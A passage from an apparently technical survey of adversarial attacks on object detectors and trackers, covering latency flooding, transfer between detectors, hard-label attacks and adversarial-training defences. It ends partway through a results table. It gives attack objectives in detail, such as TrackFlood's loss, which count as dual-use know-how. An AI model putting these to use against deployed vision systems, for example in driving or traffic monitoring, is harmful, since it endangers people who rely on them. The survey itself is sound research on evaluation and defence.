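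Shapira and colleagues warn that a cap on candidates can harm accuracy, as do Chen and colleagues. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives crowd counting and traffic monitoring as examples where a low cap could remove real objects. A cap that keeps the highest-scoring candidates would do little harm under Phantom Sponges, because the attack's loss does not reward raising a false box far above 0.25, so a real car at 0.8 would outrank most false boxes. But Overload keeps raising confidence beyond the threshold, and an attacker who knows about the cap could make false boxes outrank real ones. The cap would still limit the delay, but the detector could lose the real objects.

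A time limit has a similar weakness. A system that abandons frames that take too long avoids a long queue but has no detections for those frames. Chen and colleagues add that when a timeout interrupts a batch, the system may also skip the remaining images.

### Training the detector to resist flooding

Wang and colleagues instead trained the detector to produce fewer false boxes, using adversarial training. They first examined where the time goes during an attack. On the two Jetson boards they tested, computation was the main bottleneck. On desktop GPUs, moving data between the GPU and the CPU took most of the time. They expressed the requirement for real-time processing as

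α × |C|² / S + β × |C| / B < T − T_network

where S is the speed at which the GPU computes IoUs, B is now the bandwidth between GPU and CPU, T is the time available per frame, T_network is the time the network takes, and α and β are constants. The first term is the cost of comparisons and the second the cost of data transfer. The largest |C| that satisfies the inequality is the number of boxes the hardware can afford. Their printed solution for |C| appears to have a sign error, since it would allow fewer boxes when more time was available, but the inequality itself is sound.

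They generated the training perturbations using the detector's own objectness loss. Perturbations that raise this loss changed the detector's output in nearly the same direction as Overload did (cosine similarity of 0.875 to 0.95, where 1 means identical direction). For the classification loss, the similarity was only 0 to 0.2. This fits the formulas, because raising objectness on empty background increases both Overload's objective and the objectness loss.

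They also observed that false boxes appeared earlier in the background than on real objects, and with smaller pixel changes. They therefore gave the background extra weight in training, to stop false boxes while preserving as much accuracy on real objects as possible.

Under attack, the trained detector ran at 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX (about 23 milliseconds per frame), compared with 13 (about 77 milliseconds) without the defence. Wang and colleagues also report an accuracy gain of up to 8–10% over two earlier defences under attack, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. They tested YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. Unlike an admission cap, training does not guarantee a limit on the number of boxes, so an attack that gets past it can still send thousands to NMS.

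### Flooding the tracker when there is no NMS

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 can run with a one-to-one head, which needs no NMS, so extra detections don't slow the detector itself. But many systems pass the detections to a tracker, which links each object to the same object in earlier frames. With M existing tracks and N current detections, the tracker computes M × N match scores, one for each pair, and choosing the best set of matches can take time proportional to the cube of the larger of M and N. False tracks also persist for a while after their boxes disappear, so they add work in later frames.

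Earlier work had already attacked trackers that use the output of detectors with NMS. According to Gu and Gao's survey, the SlowTrack attack raised the average number of tracks held by one tracker, ByteTrack, from 21 to 1,678 on a Jetson AGX Orin. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds, and the tracking accuracy score fell from 57.2 to 1.1.

*TrackFlood* applies the idea to detectors without NMS. Gu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the survey, tested YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector that outputs a fixed set of 300 predictions. For the two YOLO models, the attack maximises a flood term plus a small multiple of a spread term:

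flood = Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = sigmoid( 50 × (cᵢ − 0.25) )

spread = variance of the boxes' horizontal positions + variance of their vertical positions

Here cᵢ is the confidence of candidate i, 0.25 is the detection threshold, and wᵢ weights the variances. wᵢ is close to 0 for candidates well below the threshold and close to 1 for those well above it, so the flood term approximates the number of detections. A candidate at 0.24 contributes 0.38 and one at 0.26 contributes 0.62. The attack sets wᵢ to zero in the grey padding around the camera image, because an attacker couldn't alter the padding.

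The spread term rewards boxes that lie far apart, since the tracker is more likely to treat them as separate objects. Its influence is probably small. Positions run from 0 to 1, so each variance can be at most 0.25, and the attack multiplies their sum by 0.1. The term can therefore add at most 0.05 to the objective, compared with about 1 for one extra detection.

The flood term's gradient is also weak far below the threshold. Its slope with respect to confidence is 12.5 at a confidence of 0.25 but only 0.002 at 0.05, so the attack works mainly on candidates just below the threshold. For RT-DETR, Gu and colleagues replaced the flood term with one that pushes every prediction's confidence towards 0.55 and has a constant slope until the confidence reaches that value.

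They trained universal perturbations on KITTI driving video and tested them on 593 other frames, running both the detector and the tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin. In every test, the detector's running time stayed within 1% of its time on clean frames. The combined time of the detector and tracker rose as follows.

| Detector | ByteTrack, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 8/255 | ByteTrack, 32/255 | OC-SORT, 32/255 |
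|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 (0%) | 2.11 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18 (0%) | 1.37 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 (0%) | 1.11 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) | 2.19 (78%) |

*Median time as a multiple of the time on clean frames. Brackets give the share of frames that missed a deadline of 33 milliseconds. ByteTrack and OC-SORT are trackers.*

At the usual budget of eight levels, the slowdown was measurable but neither tracker missed a deadline. The severe delays required a budget of 32 levels, which Gu and colleagues treat as a stress test. At that budget, YOLOv10 produced an average of 238 detections per frame, compared with about 6 on clean frames. YOLO26 produced only 98, slightly more than its 88 at 16 levels.

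A third tracker, BOT-SORT, did miss deadlines at a budget of eight levels, but much of the cause was an image-processing step that estimates camera motion and takes the same time however many detections there are. With YOLOv10, BOT-SORT missed the deadline on 12% of frames at eight levels and on 7% at four, where the attack had almost no effect on the median time.

Fixed overhead obscures much of the extra work here too. In a separate run with YOLOv10 and ByteTrack at eight levels, detections rose from 5.9 to 14.2 per frame and active tracks from 2.3 to 9.1. Multiplying these averages gives about 14 detection-track pairs to score per clean frame and 129 per attacked frame, roughly nine times as many. Tracking time rose only from 2.26 to 3.60 milliseconds.

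For RT-DETR with ByteTrack at eight levels, the overall slowdown also varied between runs, from 1.05 to 1.22, depending on the frames and on which trained perturbation Gu and colleagues used. They added the detector's and tracker's times together, but some systems run the two at once on different frames. In those systems, extra tracking time lowers the frame rate only if the tracker becomes slower than the detector.

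Gu and colleagues also tested a cap on the number of detections that enter the tracker in each frame. For RT-DETR, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 but admitted only 42% of the detections on clean frames, because RT-DETR reports about 23 per frame. For YOLO26, a cap of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 and admitted 95% of clean-frame detections, while a cap of 5 reduced it to 1.03 and admitted 67%. Such small delays do not justify discarding that many detections, although a cap could be more useful against the much larger floods at 32 levels. A cap also does not stop false tracks from accumulating across frames. If the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, a cap of 10 still allows about 300 of them to build up.

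## Are one-stage detectors weaker than others? Comparisons and transfer, 2018 to 2026

Chow and colleagues' results do not clearly show that one-stage detectors are easier to attack than two-stage detectors. One-stage detectors might seem weaker because they turn thousands of raw predictions into detections with little further checking. With a budget of about eight levels, TOG's untargeted attack reduced mAP on PASCAL VOC to between 0.4 and 0.9 for four one-stage models and to 2.64 for Faster R-CNN. However, all of these scores are close to zero, and the order of the detectors changes with the attack.

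| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.86 | 2.64 |
| AFOG | 2.28 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
| PGD on the classification loss | not tested | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| PGD on the localisation loss | not tested | 5.3 | 0.2 |

*mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent, with a budget of about eight levels. Clean scores were 83.4, 76.1 and 67.4 in the first two rows, and 76.2 for SSD and 80.4 for Faster R-CNN in the last two.*

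YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN performed almost equally under AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, by Li, Chen and Hu, found Faster R-CNN slightly weaker than SSD under PGD. Detectors can't be ranked at an attack budget large enough to make all of them fail.

There are plausible arguments for and against the view that one-stage detectors are weaker. A two-stage detector can reject a false proposal in its second stage, which may be why background patches that create false objects did more harm to one-stage detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also cites work on patches that found two-stage detectors harder to attack, and links this to their smaller receptive fields, which limit how far a local change can reach. On the other side, *Making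 an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) argues that having many overlapping boxes makes any detector hard to fool, because NMS picks another box when an attack defeats one. Two-stage detectors also make dense predictions, in the region proposal network.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of detectors needs several attack budgets. Two detectors might both score 80 mAP on clean images and 1 mAP at a budget of eight levels, but at a budget of one level, one might still score 60 and the other 30. In that case, only testing at the smaller budget would show which is harder to attack. The comparison could report, for example, the budget at which each detector loses half its mAP.

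The detectors should also have the same backbone, training data and input resolution. Resolution matters because the same L∞ budget allows a larger total change in a larger image. A 1000 × 600 pixel image has 1.8 million channel values, while SSD300's input has 270,000. If every value changes by eight levels, the perturbation's L2 norm is 2.6 times as large in the larger image. A larger image also shows objects in more detail, which may help the detector, so the net effect is hard to predict.

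The attack also has to suit each design. In *DetectSec*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2022) ran 13 attacks on 18 detectors and found that many conclusions about image classifiers don't carry over to detectors. For example, targeted attacks were stronger than untargeted ones against two-stage detectors. A study that used only untargeted attacks could therefore make two-stage detectors look more robust than they are. *DetectSec* may have a similar problem, since according to Nguyen and colleagues, only two of its 13 attacks specifically target object detection.

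Even the size of the PGD steps affects how much damage an attack does. Li, Chen and Hu tried steps of a tenth, a quarter, a half and all of the perturbation budget, and found that a quarter did the most damage. Earlier studies of detectors had often used steps as large as the whole budget.

### TOG and EBAD on several detectors

Nguyen and colleagues used a version of TOG to attack YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO, with a budget of ten levels. Their version was much weaker than the original, which makes it more useful for comparing detectors because the scores stay well above zero.

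| TOG attack | Faster R-CNN, one step | YOLOv3, one step | Faster R-CNN, ten steps | YOLOv3, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 17 | 15 | 56 | 59 |
| Vanishing | 23 | 24 | 31 | 39 |
| Fabrication | 12 | 14 | 23 | 27 |

*Share of clean mAP lost, in per cent, calculated from the published mAP scores.*

YOLOv3 lost more in five of the six comparisons, but most of the differences are small. The detectors also have different backbones, so even the eight-point gap under the vanishing attack isn't clear evidence about one-stage designs.

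Nguyen and colleagues compared more detectors using EBAD, an attack designed to combine several detectors. They used one detector at a time to perturb 500 COCO images, then tested all seven detectors on the perturbed images. The table also includes their results for random noise with the same budget of ten levels, measured on 5,000 images.

| Detector | Backbone | Perturbation made on this detector | Perturbations made on the other six, mean | Random noise |
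|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNetV2 | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| GLIP | Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

*Share of clean mAP lost, in per cent. DETR and GLIP are transformer-based detectors, and GLIP also learns from images paired with text.*

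Among the four detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, the one-stage FCOS lost almost the same share as the two-stage Faster R-CNN, while RetinaNet lost more. Changing YOLOv3's backbone changed the share it lost by 21 points, slightly more than the range across the four ResNet-50 detectors.

However, EBAD is a weak attack when it has full access to the detector. In a separate test on all 5,000 images, it removed 22% of YOLOv3's mAP, compared with 59% for TOG. On DETR, a perturbation made with full access did hardly more damage than one made on another detector, and neither did much more damage than noise. DETR's low figure may therefore reflect EBAD's weakness more than DETR's robustness.

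### One backbone in three kinds of detector

Li, Chen and Hu came closest to a fair test. They trained Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR on COCO with the same ResNet-50 backbone. They attacked each model with 20 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of four levels, raising the classification loss, the localisation loss, or a sum of the two that compensates for class imbalance.

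All three detectors collapsed again without a defence, so the results from adversarially trained versions are more informative. These versions started from a backbone that had already been trained to classify adversarial images. Li, Chen and Hu also repeated the training with ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone with about as many parameters as ResNet-50.

| Detector | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Combined attack |
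|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, undefended** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| **ResNet-50, adversarially trained** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| **ConvNeXt-T, adversarially trained** | | | | |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
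| FCOS | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

*mAP in per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5.*

The one-stage design makes almost no difference in this test. When each detector faces the attack that harms it most, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 versions score 25.5 mAP (Faster R-CNN), 24.0 (FCOS) and 27.4 (DN-DETR). FCOS scores lowest, but it also had the lowest clean score. Faster R-CNN and FCOS both keep 52% of their clean mAP, and DN-DETR keeps 56%. With ConvNeXt-T, the shares are 58%, 57% and 59%, in the same order.

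The backbone affects worst-case scores more than the choice of detector does. Switching to ConvNeXt-T raised these scores by 6.9, 6.4 and 3.5 points, while the largest gap between detectors with the same backbone was 3.4. Much of this gain probably reflects a better detector overall, because the clean scores rose by similar amounts.

How the backbone was trained also matters. When Li, Chen and Hu started adversarial training from an ordinary ResNet-50, FCOS scored 17.7 under the classification attack instead of 25.2, with no change to its architecture. The other two detectors scored 18.6 and 18.4, so the three designs were again within a point of each other.

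Li, Chen and Hu also moved computation from the prediction layers to the backbone. For FCOS, they added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and cut the width of the prediction layers from 256 channels to 192. The score under the classification attack rose from 31.7 to 33.3, and the detector ran slightly faster. The corresponding changes to Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR added about one point each.

This is good evidence against a large weakness in FCOS, but FCOS is the only one-stage detector in the experiment. It has no anchors or separate objectness score, so YOLOv3 with the same backbone might behave differently. Adversarial training could also have reduced differences that exist between ordinary detectors.

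### Detection transformers

DETR and its relatives pass the backbone's features through transformer layers, which let each part of the image directly influence every other part. They output a fixed number of predictions and usually don't need NMS. Neither design choice has protected them much against an attacker who has the detector's weights.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked four versions of DETR by raising the classification loss. Yahn and colleagues attacked one of those versions with AFOG. Together with the EBAD result, these tests show how much DETR's apparent robustness depends on the attack.

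| Attack on DETR with ResNet-50 | Budget, in levels | Steps | Share of clean mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 8% |
| FGSM | about 8 | 1 | 22% |
| PGD | 10 | 10 | 77% |
| AFOG | 8 | 10 | 90% |

The EBAD result uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while the others average over ten, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

Yahn and colleagues also attacked eleven other detection transformers. Two looked unusually robust to the general version of AFOG, which lowered AlignDETR's mAP from 51.4 to 18.1 and DETA's from 62.9 to 25.6. The version designed to make objects vanish lowered their mAPs to 1.6 and 3.7, so testing with the general attack alone would have overstated their robustness.

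### Corrupting the features that detectors share

An attacker without the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another detector, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers to the target. DAG transfers poorly because it is tailored to the surrogate's class scores. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* introduced UEA to address this. Wei, Liang and colleagues reasoned that many detectors use similar backbones, so corrupting backbone features should harm detectors even when their prediction layers are quite different.

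UEA trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs a perturbed one. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less obvious changes. The generator's full loss is

L = L_GAN + 0.05 × L_similarity + L_DAG + Σₘ wₘ × ‖Aₘ × (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖₂

L_GAN comes from the discriminator, L_similarity is the L2 distance between the clean and perturbed images, and L_DAG is DAG's class loss on proposals that score at least 0.7. The last term minimises the distance between Xₘ, the feature map at layer m of the backbone, and Rₘ, a random feature map that stays fixed throughout training. This replaces an object's features with a meaningless pattern. Aₘ gives more weight to places covered by high-scoring proposals than to the background. The weights wₘ are 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the two layers used.

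Wei and colleagues trained the generator against Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, using 5,011 PASCAL VOC images. They then tested the perturbed images on SSD300, which also uses VGG16.

| Perturbation | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 | |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 |
| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 |

*mAP in per cent.*

UEA is fast because its trained generator needs only one forward pass per image. Its better transfer is harder to interpret because its perturbations were probably much larger than DAG's. In Yahn and colleagues' figures for attacks on Faster R-CNN, UEA's largest change to a pixel value is about 87 levels, compared with 6 for DAG, and its L2 distortion is roughly 100 times DAG's. DAG stops once it has defeated the surrogate, so it doesn't make the larger changes that might also defeat SSD.

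A comparison with equal budgets supports this doubt. Yahn and colleagues quote earlier results for several transfer attacks on DETR, all with a budget of 16 levels and 50 iterations. DETR's mAP was 28.6 under DAG and 28.5 under UEA. GHFD, a later attack on backbone features, reduced it to 12.7, so corrupting features can help even under an equal budget. The test doesn't cover targets that share the surrogate's backbone, where UEA may still have an advantage.

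The same table compares these attacks with AFOG, which reduced DETR's score to 4.1 at half the budget. But AFOG used DETR's weights, so the lower score isn't evidence of better transfer.

### What resizing does to a perturbation

Chow and colleagues also tested whether TOG's perturbations transfer. Those made on SSD300 reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 83.43 to 56.87, even though the two detectors have different backbones. Those made on Faster R-CNN reduced SSD300's mAP only from 76.11 to 75.80, even though both detectors use VGG16.

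Resizing may be part of the explanation. SSD300 takes images of 300 × 300 pixels, YOLOv3 often 416 × 416, and Faster R-CNN usually about 1000 × 600. A detector first resizes any image of another size, and each new pixel becomes a weighted average of several old ones. If the perturbation has changed four neighbouring values by +8, +8, −8 and −8, their average change is zero.

When a perturbation's signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, halving the image's width and height averages four values at a time, which cuts the root-mean-square change from 8 levels to 4. Enlarging an image from 300 to 416 pixels by bilinear interpolation cuts it from 8 to about 5.3. Real perturbations contain patches of equal sign, so resizing weakens them less.

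Resizing also changes the scale of the pattern. A stripe three pixels wide becomes about four pixels wide when SSD300's image is enlarged for YOLOv3, and one and a half pixels wide when an image is scaled down by half. The attacker chose the pattern because the surrogate's filters responded strongly to it, and the target's filters may respond less to a wider or narrower version.

Both effects would weaken a perturbation more when it is transferred from Faster R-CNN to SSD300 than from SSD300 to YOLOv3. They fit the direction of the results but probably don't explain the whole difference, since UEA's perturbations remained effective on SSD300. An attacker could reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over several image sizes, which requires a forward and backward pass for each size.

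### Does a shared backbone help transfer?

Chow and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a backbone isn't enough for transfer, but Li, Chen and Hu found that perturbations transferred better between detectors with the same backbone. Perturbations from the three ResNet-50 detectors lowered the mAP of the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T from 55.4 on clean images to between 41.0 and 42.6, while those from FCOS with ConvNeXt-T lowered it to 36.3. The advantage was smaller for DN-DETR with ResNet-50, whose mAP fell to about 34 with ResNet-50 surrogates and to between 35 and 36 with ConvNeXt-T surrogates.

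"The same backbone" means different things in the two studies. Li, Chen and Hu started the detectors in each group from identical weights and trained the backbones at a tenth of the normal learning rate, so the backbones within each group probably stayed very similar. Chow and colleagues' SSD300 and Faster R-CNN share the VGG16 design, but ordinary training on separate tasks could have moved their weights much further apart.

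Other evidence suggests that sharing a backbone gives at most a modest advantage. In Nguyen and colleagues' EBAD tests, attacks using surrogates with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced the mAP of other ResNet-50 detectors by an average of 9.9%, compared with 7.9% for surrogates with other backbones. The gap was five points for RetinaNet, and there was none for DETR.

Nazeri and colleagues found no clear advantage either. They define the transfer rate as the target's drop in mAP divided by the surrogate's. PGD perturbations transferred to a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN at 55% when made on DETR with ResNet-50, and at 51% when made on DETR with ResNet-101. Multiplying each rate by its surrogate's drop gives a drop of about 18 points of mAP for Faster R-CNN in both cases.

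This ratio can mislead when attacks differ in strength. Nazeri and colleagues concluded that FGSM transferred best to Faster R-CNN, because its rate from DETR with ResNet-50 was 67%. But FGSM removed only 12.7 points from DETR, so a 67% rate means a loss of 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN. PGD did about twice as much damage to Faster R-CNN, despite its lower rate and smaller budget.

Nguyen and colleagues also concluded from their tests that robustness to white-box attacks is unrelated to robustness to transferred ones. YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2 lost the most accuracy to its own perturbations and the least to those from other detectors. But transferred perturbations typically reduced accuracy less than twice as much as random noise did, and the detectors most sensitive to them were generally also the most sensitive to noise. Because the transferred attacks were so weak, the transfer results may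 largely measure sensitivity to noise.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack tries to avoid patterns that work on only one detector. With M surrogates, it uses the weighted loss

L = Σₘ αₘ × Lₘ(x + δ)

where Lₘ is the attack loss on surrogate m, and the positive weights αₘ add up to 1. As with the locations in a single detector, the gradients can conflict. Where they agree, the change is more likely to affect something that many detectors rely on, including ones the attacker hasn't seen.

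EBAD also adjusts the perturbation based on a target detector's responses. Nguyen and colleagues used RetinaNet with ResNet-50 as the target, then tested the perturbed images on other detectors. The smaller ensemble contained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the larger one added FCOS and SSD.

| Unseen detector | Backbone | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
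| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 23.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 24.3 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| YOLOv3 | MobileNetV2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| RTMDet-L | its own design | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

*Share of clean mAP lost on COCO, in per cent, with a budget of ten levels.*

The larger ensemble was clearly stronger and did far more damage than noise. The three detectors with a ResNet-101 backbone lost almost the same share, although one is two-stage and the others are one-stage. YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2 lost much less, although both ensembles included a YOLOv3 with the same kind of prediction layers. Both results suggest that the backbone matters more than the rest of the detector.

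Newer detectors lost less of their mAP, including RTMDet, which is one-stage. They may be more robust, or they may differ more from the surrogates. Replacing Faster R-CNN with the newer GLIP in the two-detector ensemble made the attack stronger against both versions of Grounding DINO but weaker against all four versions of RTMDet. Grounding DINO, like GLIP, has a Swin backbone and learns from images paired with text, so similarity to the surrogates seems to matter. But even with GLIP in the ensemble, Grounding DINO lost less than 8% of its mAP. EBAD was also fairly weak when it attacked GLIP directly, so the small losses may be partly due to the attack's weakness.

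Transferred perturbations harmed detection of small objects most. With four surrogates, FCOS with ResNet-101 lost 33% of its mAP on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels in area and 25% on those larger than 96 × 96. These figures are for attacks on accuracy. Latency attacks, which need precise control over thousands of scores, have transferred poorly even between YOLO versions.

### Attacks that see only the final output

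An attacker who can send images to the target and observe its outputs doesn't have to rely on transfer, but this usually takes many queries. Nguyen and colleagues mention attacks that allow 5,000 to 100,000 queries, which a service could easily notice. GARSDC, one of the black-box attacks in Yahn and colleagues' comparison, reduced DETR's mAP to 6.0 with a budget of about 13 levels, but took more than 3,000 iterations. At one query per iteration, a detector running at 30 frames per second would need at least 100 seconds to process the queries for one image.

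The hardest version of the problem is a hard-label attack, in which the attacker sees the predicted label but no score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, developed such an attack for image classifiers. It belongs to a family of methods that search for the sign of the gradient without computing it. For a pattern d of plus and minus signs, the attacker wants to minimise

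g(d) = the smallest r for which x + r × d changes the label

A simple method starts with a plus sign at every value in the image. It flips the signs in one half and keeps the change if g falls, then does the same with the other half. It continues with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. Each comparison requires queries at several values of r, but no gradients or scores.

Trying whole patterns at random is impractical. By the paper's bound, a 50% chance of finding a pattern with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the gradient would require about 1.5 × 10¹³ attempts, even for a 32 × 32 pixel image. Searching in blocks is much more efficient, but a block may contain some values that should increase and others that should decrease. Flipping them together produces gains and losses that cancel, as gradients from different locations do in a detector.

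The 2026 attack improves both the starting pattern and the choice of blocks. It builds the starting pattern without any queries, using the strength of coarse and fine textures in the clean image. It then flips blocks that follow this pattern instead of cutting the image into equal pieces. It beat earlier methods on several image datasets, especially with few queries, and also worked on segmentation networks and commercial classification services.

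These results are only indirect evidence about detectors. A classifier returns one label, so the attacker knows immediately whether a change has succeeded, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes, and the attacker has to decide what counts as success, such as the loss of one chosen object. NMS also complicates the search, because another box can replace one that fails. But most detectors return box coordinates and confidence scores, which the attacker could use to see whether a change is helping before any object disappears.

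## Defences and what they cost, 2019 to 2026

The most widely tested defence against loss-maximising attacks is adversarial training, in which the detector learns from perturbed images. Detectors trained this way keep some accuracy under attacks that reduce an undefended detector's accuracy to almost zero, but they do worse on clean images. Other defences change the network's layers, clean the image before detection, or check the detector against a second model. Tests of these defences are only meaningful if the attacker knew about the defence and attacked it too.

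### Training on the worse of two perturbations

Zhang and Wang designed their adversarial training around the two losses of SSD. For each training image, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a random starting point within eight levels of the image.
2. From there, take one full-sized sign step that raises the classification loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. From the same starting point, do the same for the localisation loss.
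4. Compute the total loss on both perturbed images and keep the one with the higher total.
5. Update the network's weights to lower the total loss on that image.

The update doesn't use the clean image itself. Each update needs three backward passes instead of one, two for the perturbations and one for the weights.

| Perturbations used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
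|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Worse of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

*mAP of SSD on PASCAL VOC 2007, in per cent, with an L∞ budget of eight levels.*

The detector lost a third of its clean accuracy but scored about 30 under attacks that had reduced the standard detector to 1.5 or less. Other one-stage designs also became more robust. This training raised YOLOv3's score under DAG from 0.1 to 27.6. On COCO, SSD's clean score fell from 39.8 to 27.8, while its score under RAP rose from 2.8 to 16.5. Small objects and classes that look alike remained difficult.

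Training on the summed loss, the usual method for classifiers, did worst on clean images and worse than the selection rule under every attack. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the misaligned gradients of the two tasks. Where the gradients point in different directions, a step along their sum compromises between the two tasks, so training rarely exposes the detector to a full-strength attack on either one.

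This explanation is incomplete. To first order, a sign step on the summed loss raises the total at least as much as a sign step on either part, so the selection rule doesn't find perturbations with a higher total loss. If the rule helps, it may be because the detector trains on attacks on each part of the loss separately.

### Balancing objects and classes

A summed loss can also neglect some of the objects in an image. The loss on one badly misclassified box has no upper limit, so that box can dominate the total, and a class with many boxes can outweigh a class with few. In their 2021 work on class-aware training, Chen and colleagues addressed both problems when generating perturbations. They capped the classification and localisation losses of each box at 6, then averaged within each class before averaging over classes:

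L = (1/C) × Σ_c (1/n_c) × Σ_j [ min(class loss of j, 6) + min(box loss of j, 6) ]

Here C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of default boxes matched to class c, and j runs over those boxes. If 30 boxes match a person and 3 match a bottle, a plain average gives the person 91% of the weight, while this one gives each class half. The cap stops a box's class loss from influencing the perturbation once the probability of its true class falls below about 0.25%. The attack has already succeeded on that box by then, so further steps can target other boxes.

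They also tested an object-wise version, which has the cap but not the class weights. To save time, they used a fast form of adversarial training that repeats each batch four times and carries the perturbation over from one repeat to the next.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, classification | VOC, localisation | COCO, clean | COCO, classification | COCO, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
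| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Worse of the two, fast version | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| Class-wise | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

*mAP of SSD in per cent, under ten PGD steps with a budget of eight levels.*

On PASCAL VOC, the main benefit over Zhang and Wang's rule was about five points of clean accuracy, and the class weights added nothing. Many VOC images contain only one class, which makes the class-wise loss a constant multiple of the object-wise loss. The gradient then has the same sign, so the perturbation is the same. COCO images contain more classes, and there the class weights raised the score under the classification attack from 10.0 to 14.2.

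The training didn't make the classes equally robust. Under an attack that used the class-weighted loss, the class-wise detector scored 43.5 on cars but 8.7 on cats and 3.3 on cows. An average over classes can therefore hide almost complete failure on some of them.

### RobustDet and the smaller step

Dong and colleagues tried to avoid any drop in accuracy on clean images. They took an adversarially trained SSD, trained it a little further on either clean or perturbed images, and measured its loss on images of the other kind. The loss rose for most images. They concluded that one set of weights has to compromise between the two kinds of image.

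Their detector, RobustDet, therefore adjusts its weights to the image. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at the image first and outputs M weights π₁ to π_M that add up to 1. Each convolutional layer holds M sets of filters and uses their weighted mixture:

θ = π₁ × θ₁ + π₂ × θ₂ + … + π_M × θ_M

Training pushes the discriminator to give similar weights to images of the same kind and different weights to clean and perturbed images. The detector can then, in effect, use one set of filters for clean images and another for perturbed ones. Another version adds a reconstruction loss, which requires the clean image to be recoverable from the perturbed image's features.

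RobustDet's reported results were far better than those of any earlier method. It scored 75.4 on clean PASCAL VOC images, two points below a standard SSD, 41.5 under the classification attack and 45.2 under the localisation attack. Adding the reconstruction loss raised the scores under attack to 45.9 and 49.1.

They didn't hold when the attack's step size changed. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with the same budget of eight levels but reduced the step size from eight levels to two.

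| SSD trained with | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
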